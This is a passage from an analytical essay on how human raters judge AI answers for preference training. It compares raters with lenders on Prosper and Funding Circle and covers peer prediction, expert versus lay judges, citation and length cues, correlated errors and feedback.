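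In a third type, which grew out of Drazen Prelec's 2004 "Bayesian truth serum," raters also predict what others will report and earn money for accurate predictions. Raters who know that everyone judges answers by length can predict those reports very accurately.

These schemes are usually designed so that honest reporting is each rater's best choice if the others do the same. Many proofs that honesty also pays the whole group best assume that each rater has only one private impression of each item. Gao and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, students who grade each other's essays can see the length and the spelling mistakes at a glance, while judging the argument takes work. They prove that no scheme can guarantee that careful, honest reporting pays everyone best if it uses only the raters' reports and is designed without advance knowledge of how their impressions are distributed.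 Such a scheme cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

Even without a shared cue, raters may gain by misreporting close calls. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that reward schemes that encourage honesty when raters see an essay as simply good or bad generally fail to do so when impressions come in degrees, as real ones do. A grader who finds an essay slightly below the standard, but expects most others to pass it, may earn more by passing it too.

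The experimental evidence is mixed. According to Gao and colleagues, several studies found that people reported truthfully under such schemes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes another study, in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid better. People with no incentive to be truthful often told the truth anyway, so the payments made things worse. Players had many rounds to learn, which may have made coordination easier than it would be for raters who never see each other's picks. But telling the truth in the game took no effort, while raters are also tempted to save themselves work.

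*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves. A model's answer scores well if it helps an "expert" model predict another model's answer to the same question. The idea is that honest, informative answers are better predictors. This removes the human temptation to save effort, but if the models share a misconception, one model's false answer may also help predict another's.

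### A few checks by someone trusted

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme for cases where a trusted person can judge some of the items. In a class where students grade essays, for example, a teaching assistant also grades a random sample of them. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a constant amount for the rest, whatever their classmates report.

Adding peer prediction to these checks can actually make them less effective. Suppose the trusted judge is right 90% of the time. A rater who checks, and is right 70% of the time, agrees with this judge 66% of the time, and one who goes by length agrees 50% of the time. Checking therefore gains 16 cents per dollar when the trusted judge looks at the item. If the company pays for agreement with other raters on the remaining items, and they all go by length, checking loses 40 cents there. The trusted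 judge must then look at a share t of the items such that:

0.16 × t > 0.40 × (1 − t)

This gives t > 71%, even if checking takes no effort. With constant pay for the remaining items, nothing offsets the 16 cents, so a much smaller share is enough if the reward covers the rater's effort. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the simple scheme needs fewer trusted checks than any suitable peer-prediction scheme they knew of. Two of them had used such a system successfully in a large class for three years.

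A developer could do the same with answers on tax or medicine, where specialists can judge a sample. Raters would still need to know enough for their effort to make a difference. When no specialist can settle a question, the developer has no trusted report to pay for, and a flat wage may do less harm than paying raters to agree.

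## What the judge knows

A company that asks specialists to check a sample of answers assumes that specialists judge better than lay raters. One lending platform assigned loans at random to amateurs and professionals, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two groups.

### The same loans for amateurs and institutions

Funding Circle, a British platform founded in 2010, arranges loans to small businesses. In its main market, private individuals each funded part of a loan through an auction like Prosper's, with bids starting at £20. In May 2014 Funding Circle opened a second market, where pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and other institutions could buy whole loans. It sent each new loan to one market or the other at random. If no institution bought a loan, Funding Circle offered it to the individuals without telling them that institutions had turned it down.

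Mohammadi and Shafi (2017), in *How Wise Are Crowd?*, compared 3,334 loans that individuals funded with 3,613 that institutions funded, all before October 2015, leaving out refused loans. The average interest rate was 9.85% in both groups, but 12% of the individuals' loans fell in the two riskiest credit bands, compared with 8% of the institutions'. Among loans with the same credit band, size, length and purpose, individuals received 0.40 percentage points less interest, or about £4 a year on every £1,000 lent. Their borrowers defaulted about as often, so individuals earned less for the same risk.

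The finding on defaults is provisional. Many of the loans ran for four or five years, but the data end in March 2016, by which time only about 2% had defaulted. The random assignment also looks imperfect. Band A made up 29% of the loans that went first to institutions and only 19% of those that went to individuals, a gap too large to be chance if the odds of assignment never changed. Perhaps Funding Circle sent more loans to institutions in some months than in others, while the mix of borrowers was also changing.

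A later study supports the main result. Cummins, Mac an Bhaird and colleagues (2020), in *Institutional investment in online business lending markets*, tested the order in which Funding Circle assigned its loans and found no sign of bias. They then examined 3,791 loans from 2014 to 2016 whose borrowers had either repaid in full or defaulted. Institutions again received 0.40 points more interest, and their loans were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to default. But when their borrowers did default, institutions lost more of their money.

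### Poor judgement or too many bidders?

The individuals' shortfall was 0.42 points on loans to limited companies, whose owners risk less of their own money, and 0.22 points on loans to other firms. It also depended heavily on the size of the loan. The figures in the table follow from Mohammadi and Shafi's estimates.

| Size of loan | Individuals' interest rate compared with institutions' |
|---|---|
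| £10,000 | 1.2 points lower |
| £50,000 | 0.3 points lower |
| £100,000 | 0.1 points higher |

Mohammadi and Shafi suggest two reasons. Individuals may lack the expertise to assess risky firms, and they may not bother to study a small loan. Their data cannot separate the two. The second reason is also weaker than it looks, because a larger loan may have more lenders rather than a larger stake for each.

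Competition between bidders could produce much of the same pattern without any difference in judgement. A loan of £10,000 needs few bids, so if hundreds of people have money to lend that week, they will push its rate down far. A loan of £100,000 uses up more of the bids, including those at higher rates. An institution that buys a whole loan may face no rivals and can take something close to the borrower's maximum rate.

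Some of Mohammadi and Shafi's other results fit this explanation. Each extra point on the borrower's maximum rate raised the institutions' rate by 1.07 points and the individuals' by 0.63. They interpret the difference as individuals failing to react to a sign of risk, but we would also expect a figure close to 1 if institutions usually accepted the maximum. In late September 2015, Funding Circle stopped the auctions and began setting rates by formula. Rates in the individuals' market then rose by 0.31 points relative to property loans, which already had fixed rates, while the institutions' rates hardly changed. Cummins and colleagues found that institutions outperformed individuals only while the auctions lasted.

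*Marketplace Lending, Information Aggregation and Liquidity* reaches a similar conclusion from 7,455 auctions and 34 million bids on the leading British platform for business loans. It finds that the auctions' main problem was sudden changes in the supply of money, which moved interest rates away from the levels justified by what lenders knew about the borrowers.

Raters only rank answers, so the relevant comparison is how well each group of lenders told good loans from bad ones. Mohammadi and Shafi found no significant difference in how closely the two groups' interest rates tracked later defaults, but with only about 135 defaults, they could have missed a moderate difference.

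Another test of the institutions' skill is which loans they refuse, and the results are mixed. In Mohammadi and Shafi's data, 4.0% of the loans that institutions refused later defaulted, compared with 1.8% of those they accepted. But Cummins and colleagues could not distinguish the refusals in their sample from random rejections. In their simulations, a simple statistical model of default would have cut the institutions' losses on £86 million of loans by about £2.5 million in a bad scenario.

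### Judging people and judging businesses

Expert lenders had only a small advantage in returns over other lenders on Prosper's consumer loans (Lin, Sias and Wei, 2023, *Experts vs. Nonexperts in Online Crowdfunding Markets*). An earlier version of the paper, *Institutional Investors in Online Crowdfunding*, reported that institutions' portfolios did not necessarily outperform those of retail investors.

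Everyday experience may explain why amateurs do better with people than with firms. Most adults have managed a household budget, and many have missed a payment or know someone who has. They can ask themselves whether they could afford a borrower's debts on the borrower's income. Few have read a wholesaler's accounts or know how long its customers take to pay.

None of these studies tests this explanation, and Prosper and Funding Circle also differed in country, period and how institutions took part. Experts do sometimes have an advantage on consumer loans. In a study of personal lending, Vallée and Zeng found that sophisticated investors consistently outperformed others. Their lead shrank when the platform gave investors less information, which suggests that expertise helps only when investors have information to apply it to.

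If the explanation is right, lay raters should do well on questions close to ordinary life. Someone with no special training can tell whether a letter of apology sounds sincere or a recipe leaves out a step, but has little basis for choosing between two paragraphs that disagree about how to treat kidney disease.

### Researchers who vote on answers about research

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. A search system finds up to 30 relevant excerpts from papers. Two models each use these excerpts to write an answer with citations, and the user votes without a set standard of correctness.

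The first voters were 102 researchers in engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. All were graduate students who had published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Zhao and colleagues report 20,832 votes, which may include some from users the site admitted later.

The table compares these voters with those on Search Arena, where anyone could vote. The figures are Bradley–Terry coefficients.

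| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, while the same lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations lowers it to 46%. Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations as well as supporting ones, so the votes of SciArena's researchers depended much more on whether a citation supported the answer. In lens model terms, the researchers' weights were closer to the ones that predict the truth, which raises G.

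Expertise is only one possible reason for the difference. Zhao and colleagues asked the models for plain text, then used another model to remove any remaining formatting and standardize the citation style. Even a lay reader might pay more attention to the content when there are no headings or bold type. The 102 researchers also had an hour of training and asked different questions than Search Arena's users did.

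The two studies also counted citations differently. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the negative coefficient might come mainly from the contradicting ones. They don't mention adjusting for length in this part of their analysis, which covered 3,000 votes and used a language model to classify the citations.

The researchers' votes were consistent. Zhao and colleagues had a second expert from a closely related field judge 400 of the comparisons, and the two experts agreed 82% of the time. When the original researchers judged comparisons again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. The crowdworkers whose reading de Langis and colleagues tracked agreed only about five times out of eight.

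These votes were hard for language models to predict. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, picked the researchers' preferred answer 65.1% of the time. If experts agree with each other but a model reading the same text cannot predict their choice, the experts may be using knowledge that is not in the text. Such knowledge would raise C in the lens model. But experts may also share tastes that the models did not detect, and the votes do not distinguish between the two explanations.

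Even researchers cannot always judge answers outside their own fields. SciArena had three of its authors review 150 votes by outside users. They did not know enough to judge 17 of the votes, and they considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

### Fewer citations, more sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and 169 from ResearchQA, a similar dataset with votes from annotators who had or were pursuing doctorates. In both datasets, the voters could consult the cited sources. The new analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures by entropy:

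D = −Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, the number of citations doubles but the diversity is still 2. If five of the eight citations go to one paper and one to each of the others, the diversity falls to about 1.5.

The table shows how many percentage points a typical lead (one standard deviation) in each feature adds to an answer's chance of winning, with the other features held constant.

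| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Citations that do not match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

Researchers apparently preferred answers that drew on many papers and disliked repeated citations to the same ones. This makes sense, because a fifth citation to one paper gives the reader little new evidence. But the effects on SciArena are small, and the effect of drawing on many papers is only just statistically significant.

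The negative effect of the number of citations is compatible with SciArena's own coefficient of 0.039, which corresponds to a gain of about 1 point, because the two estimates measure different things. Zhao and colleagues estimated what happens when an answer has more citations and whatever usually accompanies them. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of more citations when the diversity, length and content stay the same.

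The difference can be large. Suppose that an answer with a typical lead in citations also has 0.7 of a typical lead in diversity and 0.5 of one in unique content. The combined effect is then:

−3.5 + 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 4.2 = −0.1

The penalty almost disappears. Reaching +1 would take an even stronger overlap, so other differences probably contributed. For example, Hou and colleagues dropped ties and used a different statistical model.

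The same reasoning applies to length. SciArena's researchers seemed to slightly favour longer answers, but this preference disappeared when Hou and colleagues held content and citations constant. So the researchers may have liked what the longer answers contained rather than their length.

### Experts who preferred the longer answer

In ResearchQA, by contrast, a typical lead in length raised an answer's probability of winning by 21.4 points, from 50% to about 71%. The 95% confidence interval is 13.9 to 29.0 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. These voters were also experts, and they could open the sources.

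But all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them tended to write both longer and better answers, a preference for its better answers would look like a preference for length. Hou and colleagues adjusted for each model's general strength in their SciArena analysis but not in their ResearchQA analysis. The 21.4-point figure is therefore poor evidence of how much experts like length itself. It is still a reason not to assume that raters with doctorates are unaffected by length.

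Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. On SciArena, three of them favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points for a typical lead in length, although the researchers who judged the pairs showed no such preference. The fourth model, which its developers had trained to judge answers, did not favour longer answers either. Because all the judges saw the same pairs, differences in the questions cannot explain this contrast.

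Unlike the researchers, these models could not open the cited sources. An experiment with the ResearchQA answers suggests that this affected their judgement. Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years of publication lowered the models' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the links to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. A scrambled title is visible on the page, but a reader usually has to open a link to discover that it leads to the wrong paper.

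### Isolating expertise

A cleaner test of expertise would give specialists and lay readers the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions, format and time. Researchers could plant an error in each pair. In half of the pairs, only a specialist should notice it, such as recommending a drug that is unsafe for a patient with kidney disease. In the other half, anyone could find it by opening a source. If specialists did better only on the first kind, their advantage would come from knowledge. If they also did better on the second, they would probably be checking more carefully too.

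The medical study by Shekar and colleagues came close to this design because lay people judged answers that physicians had already graded. But only the physicians knew that an AI had written the answers, so the two groups had slightly different tasks.

The specialist's field matters too. A cardiologist may be little better than a lay reader at judging an answer about tax, and may be more confident. SciArena's second experts came from closely related fields, so their 82% agreement does not show how often experts would agree if a company sent questions to whichever expert was available.

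### When the answer is beyond the expert

Specialists have an advantage only while they know more than the answer requires. A simple model shows how this advantage can shrink. Suppose a rater can settle a share k of comparisons from knowledge, and on the rest relies on cues that point to the better answer with probability g. The rater's chance of choosing correctly is then:

k + (1 − k) × g

The values in the table are invented. In the last column, the cues have become misleading, as may happen after a model learns to produce them.

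| Rater | Comparisons settled from knowledge | Correct if g = 55% | Correct if g = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 10% | 59.5% | 50.5% |
| Specialist, familiar material | 70% | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Specialist, mostly beyond current knowledge | 20% | 64.0% | 56.0% |

The specialist is far more accurate than the lay reader on familiar material and loses little accuracy when the cues become unreliable. The specialist is only about five points more accurate on material that is mostly beyond both of them, and may not notice the difference in material because the answer still uses familiar terms and cites familiar papers.

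Knowledge that helps a judge spot errors should stay useful for longer than knowledge that helps confirm a right answer. A kidney specialist may be unable to tell whether a new theory about a disease is true, but can still reject it if it misreports a well-known trial or contradicts itself. If two answers both pass these checks, the specialist has to choose between them using much the same cues as anyone else.

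Expertise can be a disadvantage when an answer is right and the field is wrong. Suppose specialists believe a treatment is harmless, and a model correctly concludes from scattered evidence that it is not. A specialist may see this answer as an elementary mistake, while a lay reader with no opinion would at least have an even chance of choosing it. Specialists in the same field are also likely to misjudge the answer in the same way, so checking whether they agree would not reveal the error.

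Sources and worked steps can extend what a specialist can judge. A researcher who could not have written a review of 30 papers can still check whether five of its citations support the claims they are cited for. This takes longer than reading the answer and tests only the parts that come with sources or steps, so the researcher may miss an unsupported inference between two well-cited sentences.

Experts can also decline to judge, as SciArena did with 17 of the votes it reviewed. Google reportedly took this option away from some of its raters. Letting experts decline keeps guesses out of the preference data, but it also removes the questions they find hardest. The reward model then learns only from comparisons that experts could make, much as lenders at Prosper learned only from the loans they had funded. It still has to score answers to the harder questions, and there are no verdicts to check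 those scores against.

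## How judgements are pooled and whether the outcome comes back

A single lender at Prosper may have judged no better than a single rater. The interest rates that predicted default so well came from auctions, which combined the bids of dozens of people. Developers also combine raters' choices, but in a different way. Lenders could later see who had repaid, whereas raters seldom learn whether the answer they favoured was true.

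### How an auction turns bids into a price

Suppose a borrower asks for $900 at no more than 20%, and ten lenders read the listing, each willing to lend $200. The lowest rates they would accept are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 22 and 25%. The two most sceptical lenders stay out because they want more than 20%. The four lowest bids supply $800 and the bid at 14% supplies the last $100, so the borrower pays 14%.

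This follows the rule Iyer and colleagues describe, in which the highest winning bid sets the price. Liu, Wei and Xiao (2018), in *Platform Mispricing and Lender Learning in Peer-to-Peer Lending*, say instead that the lowest rate among the outbid lenders set it. Both rules give 14% here, because half of the 14% lender's bid wins and the other half loses.

The ten opinions average 15.6%, but the price is 14%, and it would still be 14% if the two sceptics had wanted 60%. But the price depends on how many people read the listing. With twenty lenders, two holding each opinion, it would fall to 12% even though nobody thought better of the borrower.

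The winners are the lenders with the highest opinion of the borrower. If the average opinion is right and the loan deserves 15.6%, all five winners have lent at too low a rate. Economists call this the winner's curse, and bidders who understand it ask for a higher rate than their own estimate. Prosper's lenders may not have asked for enough, which would fit their low returns.

Lenders could choose their loans and decide how much to bid, so those who knew more could have more influence. Suppose an eleventh lender knows that the borrower is reliable and bids $800 at 9%. The lender at 10% supplies the remaining $100, and the price falls from 14% to 10%. But if the eleventh lender knew that the borrower was a fraud, they could only stay away, since the auction offered no way to bet against a borrower, and the price would remain 14%.

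When nearly all lenders stayed away, the borrower got no loan. *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (Zhang and Liu, 2012) followed 49,693 seven-day listings at Prosper from February 2006 to September 2008. Only 12.3% raised the full amount, and the others raised an average of 4.2% of the amount requested.

### What a reward model averages

Paid raters usually judge whatever comparisons the company assigns them. A rater who knows nothing about the subject has as much influence as a specialist, and a rater who thinks both answers are wrong may still have to choose one. But rating has an advantage over the auction in that a rater who spots a dangerous error can vote against the answer, and that vote counts as much as a vote for it.

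The two methods also pool different things. At Prosper, the median funded loan had 115 bidders, all judging the same borrower. A comparison between two AI answers may have only one rater. The reward model compensates by learning from comparisons of many similar answers, so it mostly averages raters' reactions to features that many answers share.

This process can lose knowledge that only a few raters have. Suppose a model often recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. One rater in fifty knows the dose is dangerous and always rejects answers that recommend it. The other 49 don't know, and choose those answers 57% of the time because they are well presented. The answers then win 0.98 × 57% = 56% of their comparisons, so training favours them. A reward model with enough medical knowledge might learn what the rejected answers have in common, but a weaker one would treat the specialists' choices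 as random error.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

Suppose n judges score the same answer. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors then has variance nσ² from the judges individually, plus n(n−1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains.

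| Number of judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 11.5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 30% |

The median number of lenders on a funded Prosper loan is sixty. Averaging sixty judgements removes almost all of the error if the judges err independently. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, sixty judges are only as good as about three independent ones, and adding 940 more hardly helps. The formula does not apply exactly to an auction price, because the price is not an average, but an error that raises every bid will also raise the price.

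Raters who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because they see the same cues and may interpret them in the same way. Suppose every rater scores long answers too high and short ones too low by the same amount, and each also makes random errors. Averaging their scores reduces the random errors but not the shared reaction to length. Here, ρ is the share of error variance that comes from the shared reaction.

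When raters share an error that favours the wrong answer, a majority can do worse than a single rater. Suppose raters choose the right answer 65% of the time when it is more polished and 45% of the time when it is less polished, and both cases are equally common. A single rater is right 55% of the time overall. A majority of 61 raters is right 99% of the time when the right answer is more polished but only 22% of the time when it is less polished, for an average of 60%. If each rater had a 55% chance of being right on every comparison, the majority would be right 78% of the time.

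Prosper's lenders shared at least one such error. Borrowers could join groups, whose leaders could endorse them and promise to press them to repay. Among funded loans, Zhang and Liu estimate that group members attracted $209 more on the first day than similar borrowers outside groups, yet defaulted at about twice the rate. They suggest that riskier borrowers tended to join groups and that lenders did not know this or underestimated it. Dozens of lenders bid on each loan, but this did not correct the error because many of them made it.

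A developer cannot calculate ρ from the picks alone, because raters may agree out of knowledge or habit. In the table, however, five judges with independent errors leave less error than a thousand with ρ at 0.3. A developer might therefore get more for its money from a few raters who judge in different ways, such as a pharmacist, a statistician and someone who opens every source, than from many who all read quickly for style.

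### When following others is informative

Prosper's lenders could also see how much money a listing had already raised, and Zhang and Liu estimate that an extra $1,000 attracted another $256 the next day. They compared each listing with itself on different days, so something that stayed the same, like a good photograph, cannot explain the effect. They also accounted for a nearly full listing being more likely to become a loan.

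Lenders followed each other selectively. The extra $1,000 attracted about $358 if the borrower was in the worst credit category or had no credit grade, and $145 otherwise. Zhang and Liu argue that lenders who saw money going to a borrower with bad credit inferred that the earlier lenders knew something good about the borrower. Lenders followed each other less when friends had endorsed the borrower, presumably because the endorsements already explained the popularity. A simpler explanation for part of the difference between credit categories may be that listings from safe borrowers fill quickly, after which a new lender has to undercut an earlier one, which leaves less room for growth. The estimates allow for how much of the loan was still unfunded, but perhaps not fully.

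Following others makes sense if they know something and have made up their own minds. Suppose half of all borrowers are good, and each lender has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Two lenders with good impressions bid without seeing each other's bids. The odds that the borrower is good are then (0.7 / 0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. A third lender who sees both bids but has a bad impression should lower the odds to 2.3 to 1, which still favours lending. The third lender therefore bids regardless of his or her own impression, as does everyone after that, so a hundred bids may reflect only two independent judgements. If the borrower is bad, there is a 9% chance that both early lenders are wrong and everyone else follows them.

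Economists call this an information cascade. Prosper's lenders seem to have partly guarded against it. Among loans that had raised the same sum, those with more bids attracted less new money, as we would expect if lenders realised that some earlier bidders had followed others. Lenders who bid on the first day showed no tendency to follow, so their bids probably contained more independent judgement. Popularity did predict repayment. Among loans with similar listings, those that attracted bids for twice the amount requested had a default rate about 18% lower than those that attracted just enough.

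Paid raters usually work alone, so they judge without seeing each other's picks, but they rely on the same cues. Reddit users can often see a comment's score before they vote, so a large lead in upvotes may partly reflect the first few votes. Raters who correct an AI model's suggestion also see a judgement before making their own. If they accept the suggestion because they assume the model is more reliable than they are, their agreement adds no evidence that the suggestion is right.

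### Prosper replaces the auction

On 20 December 2010, Prosper stopped its auctions and began setting interest rates itself. It said the auctions were too complex and took too long, especially for inexperienced lenders. Under the new system, software estimated the loss on each loan from the borrower's credit score and the repayment records of similar borrowers. Prosper then sorted the loans into seven grades and charged a single rate within each. In early 2012, a borrower with an estimated loss of 1.99% paid 6.49% interest, and one with an estimated loss of 2.00% paid 9.99%.

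Lenders could no longer change the interest rate, but they could still choose which loans to fund. Liu and colleagues found that lenders funded 83.2% of the safest loans in grade A and 43.8% of the riskiest. They funded only 46.7% of the riskiest loans in the better grade, AA, which were almost as safe as the safest in grade A but paid much less interest. These gaps largely disappeared after July 2012, when Prosper let rates vary within a grade.

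Researchers disagree about whether the change was an improvement. *Market Mechanisms in Online Peer-to-Peer Lending* (2017) finds that borrowers were more likely to get a loan under the new system, but paid higher rates than in the auctions and defaulted more often. It concludes that auctions are not necessarily worse for borrowers, lenders and the platform taken together. The extra defaults are only weak evidence that the crowd had judged better than the software, since loans at higher rates are harder to repay. *A Study of Risk-Based Pricing in Peer-to-Peer Lending* (2020) supports the crowd more directly, reporting that the platform's rates reflected credit risk less closely than auction rates had, while the platform's profits rose.

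*Fintech Isn't So Different From Traditional Banking* describes the change as Prosper giving up some of the soft information that lenders had pooled in exchange for faster processing. Prosper went further in 2013, when it let institutions buy whole loans and showed lenders less soft information.

Balyuk and Davydenko (2018), in *Reintermediation in FinTech*, give more credit to the software, linking the shift away from lenders' own decisions to the platforms' expertise in evaluating loans. In the journal version, they report that most lenders now automatically fund most of the loans on offer. In the earlier draft, they also warn that platforms with little of their own money at stake may become careless, although institutional investors can threaten to leave. Evidence from China also favours a larger role for platforms. Braggion, Manconi and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Financial Intermediation*,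 estimate that moving away from the peer-to-peer model made lenders better off and increased lending, but exposed investors to the risk of being unable to withdraw their money when they needed it.

Prosper dropped the auction for speed and simplicity, so its decision is not evidence that the lenders had judged badly. Prosper's software took over from lenders much as a reward model takes over from raters. But the software learned from records of who had repaid, while a reward model learns from what raters preferred. To train a reward model in the same way, a developer would need to know which answers had turned out to be right.

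### What lenders learned from outcomes

Lenders at Prosper could learn from their mistakes, and some evidence suggests they did. A 2011 study by Freedman and Jin, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that lenders learned from how their own earlier loans had performed. In Zhang and Liu's data, loans made a year later had a default rate about 9% lower than otherwise similar loans. Learning could explain this, but the estimate is only weakly significant, and better borrowers may have joined the site.

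Feedback came slowly and was too favourable at first. By late August 2008, only 6% of the loans that Zhang and Liu followed had defaulted. Iyer and colleagues, who followed a partly overlapping set of loans for the full three years, found that 30.6% had defaulted. A lender looking at the results in the summer of 2008 could easily have concluded that the loans were much safer than they were.

Most lenders also had too few loans to learn much from their own results. The median lender had invested in 19 loans in Liu and colleagues' data, which cover the period after the auctions. A lender needs about 22 loans from each of the credit categories HR and AA to have an 80% chance of detecting that HR borrowers default more often, using default rates from the auction years and the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a cue that raises the default rate from 30% to 36% takes about 960 loans with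 the cue and 960 without it. Lenders can therefore learn from personal experience to avoid the worst credit categories, but they can hardly learn how much weight to give a photograph. This may help explain why lenders' response to race changed so little during the year that Pope and Sydnor studied.

Lenders adjusted slowly even when they did not need to wait for outcomes. All loans in a grade carried the same rate, and Prosper printed each loan's estimated loss on the listing, so lenders could earn the same interest at less risk by choosing loans with a low estimated loss. Liu and colleagues found that the share of these safer loans in the average lender's monthly investments rose by only about 0.4 percentage points a month and stopped rising after 16 to 17 months. Experienced lenders and those with more varied portfolios adjusted faster, while large investors adjusted more slowly. Lenders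 were competing for the same loans, so the share may have stopped rising because the safer loans had run out.

### Giving raters feedback

Raters may hear whether they passed a quality check or agreed with other raters. If the other raters rely on an answer's length to judge it, a rater who gets feedback about agreement learns to do the same, as does a rater who is paid for agreement.

A company could instead tell raters which answer was right whenever a specialist has settled the question. Raters could then learn much faster than lenders, because they could see the result seconds after each pick, while lenders wait up to three years. But a rater would still need hundreds of results to learn the value of a weak cue, just as a lender would need hundreds of loans.

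The company can do the counting for the raters. It could check a few thousand answers and tell them, for example, that confident answers were right no more often than hesitant ones, or that a third of the citations did not support the claim. Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed lens model studies of how people learn to judge and found that this kind of feedback, information about the task, was the most effective. Ben, the rater who was too impressed by length and tone, would raise his accuracy from 0.07 to 0.28 if he learned to weight the cues as Anna does. If many raters make Ben's mistake, correcting it also removes an error that adding raters would not remove.

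An experiment could give one group of raters no feedback, a second the result of each comparison, and a third a summary of how the cues relate to correctness. All three groups would then judge new answers that specialists had checked. Some of these answers should come from a different model, where the cues relate differently to correctness. If the raters who had received feedback did worse on those, they would have learned how the cues relate to correctness for one model rather than how to judge answers.

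### What raters believe about the model

Raters' choices also depend on what they think the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who sees a video of the car driving safely along the cliff may prefer the short road. That preference is sensible if the car will always drive this well, but dangerous if it sometimes swerves.

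The theory keeps the form of the Bradley–Terry model but scores each action by its value if the agent afterwards behaves as the rater expects. In the simplest case, a safe move earns nothing, and a risky move leads to a choice where the agent can win or lose the same amount. A rater should prefer the risky move only if the agent will make that choice correctly more than half the time.

They also prove that if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can cause a loss of up to 10 points. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the agent learns each situation separately, so it does not cover a language model, which applies what it learns from one question to others.

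Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater believed it did. The table shows the average return after training, where higher is better.

| Chance of a random move | Rater believes the agent never moves at random | Rater knows the true chance |
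|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When the agent was clumsy, a rater who knew this trained it better than one who expected perfect control and so taught it to walk too close to the cliff. At 10%, however, the rater who expected perfect control got the better result, so accurate beliefs do not guarantee better training.

They then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their choices. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which the car drove legally but either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small, and neither group differed significantly from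 the control group.

The evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks for attention and data quality. The analysis used 46 per group, and only the answers in which people were extremely confident. The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. In response, Dandekar and colleagues cite participants' written comments, which were more critical of the car's skills after the crash video.

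They recommend showing raters how the current model behaves, and doing so again as training changes the model. The sample must be representative, because a company that showed only the model's best work would be manipulating the ratings. For written answers, this could mean showing raters a random selection with the mistakes marked. Raters who have just seen the model invent three sources may open the next source it cites. If they had seen only good answers, they might accept a surprising claim as a discovery.

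The company can mark mistakes only in answers that someone has checked. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on those answers and 60% of the time on questions that nobody can settle. Raters who see a representative sample of the checked answers will then trust the model too much on the rest.
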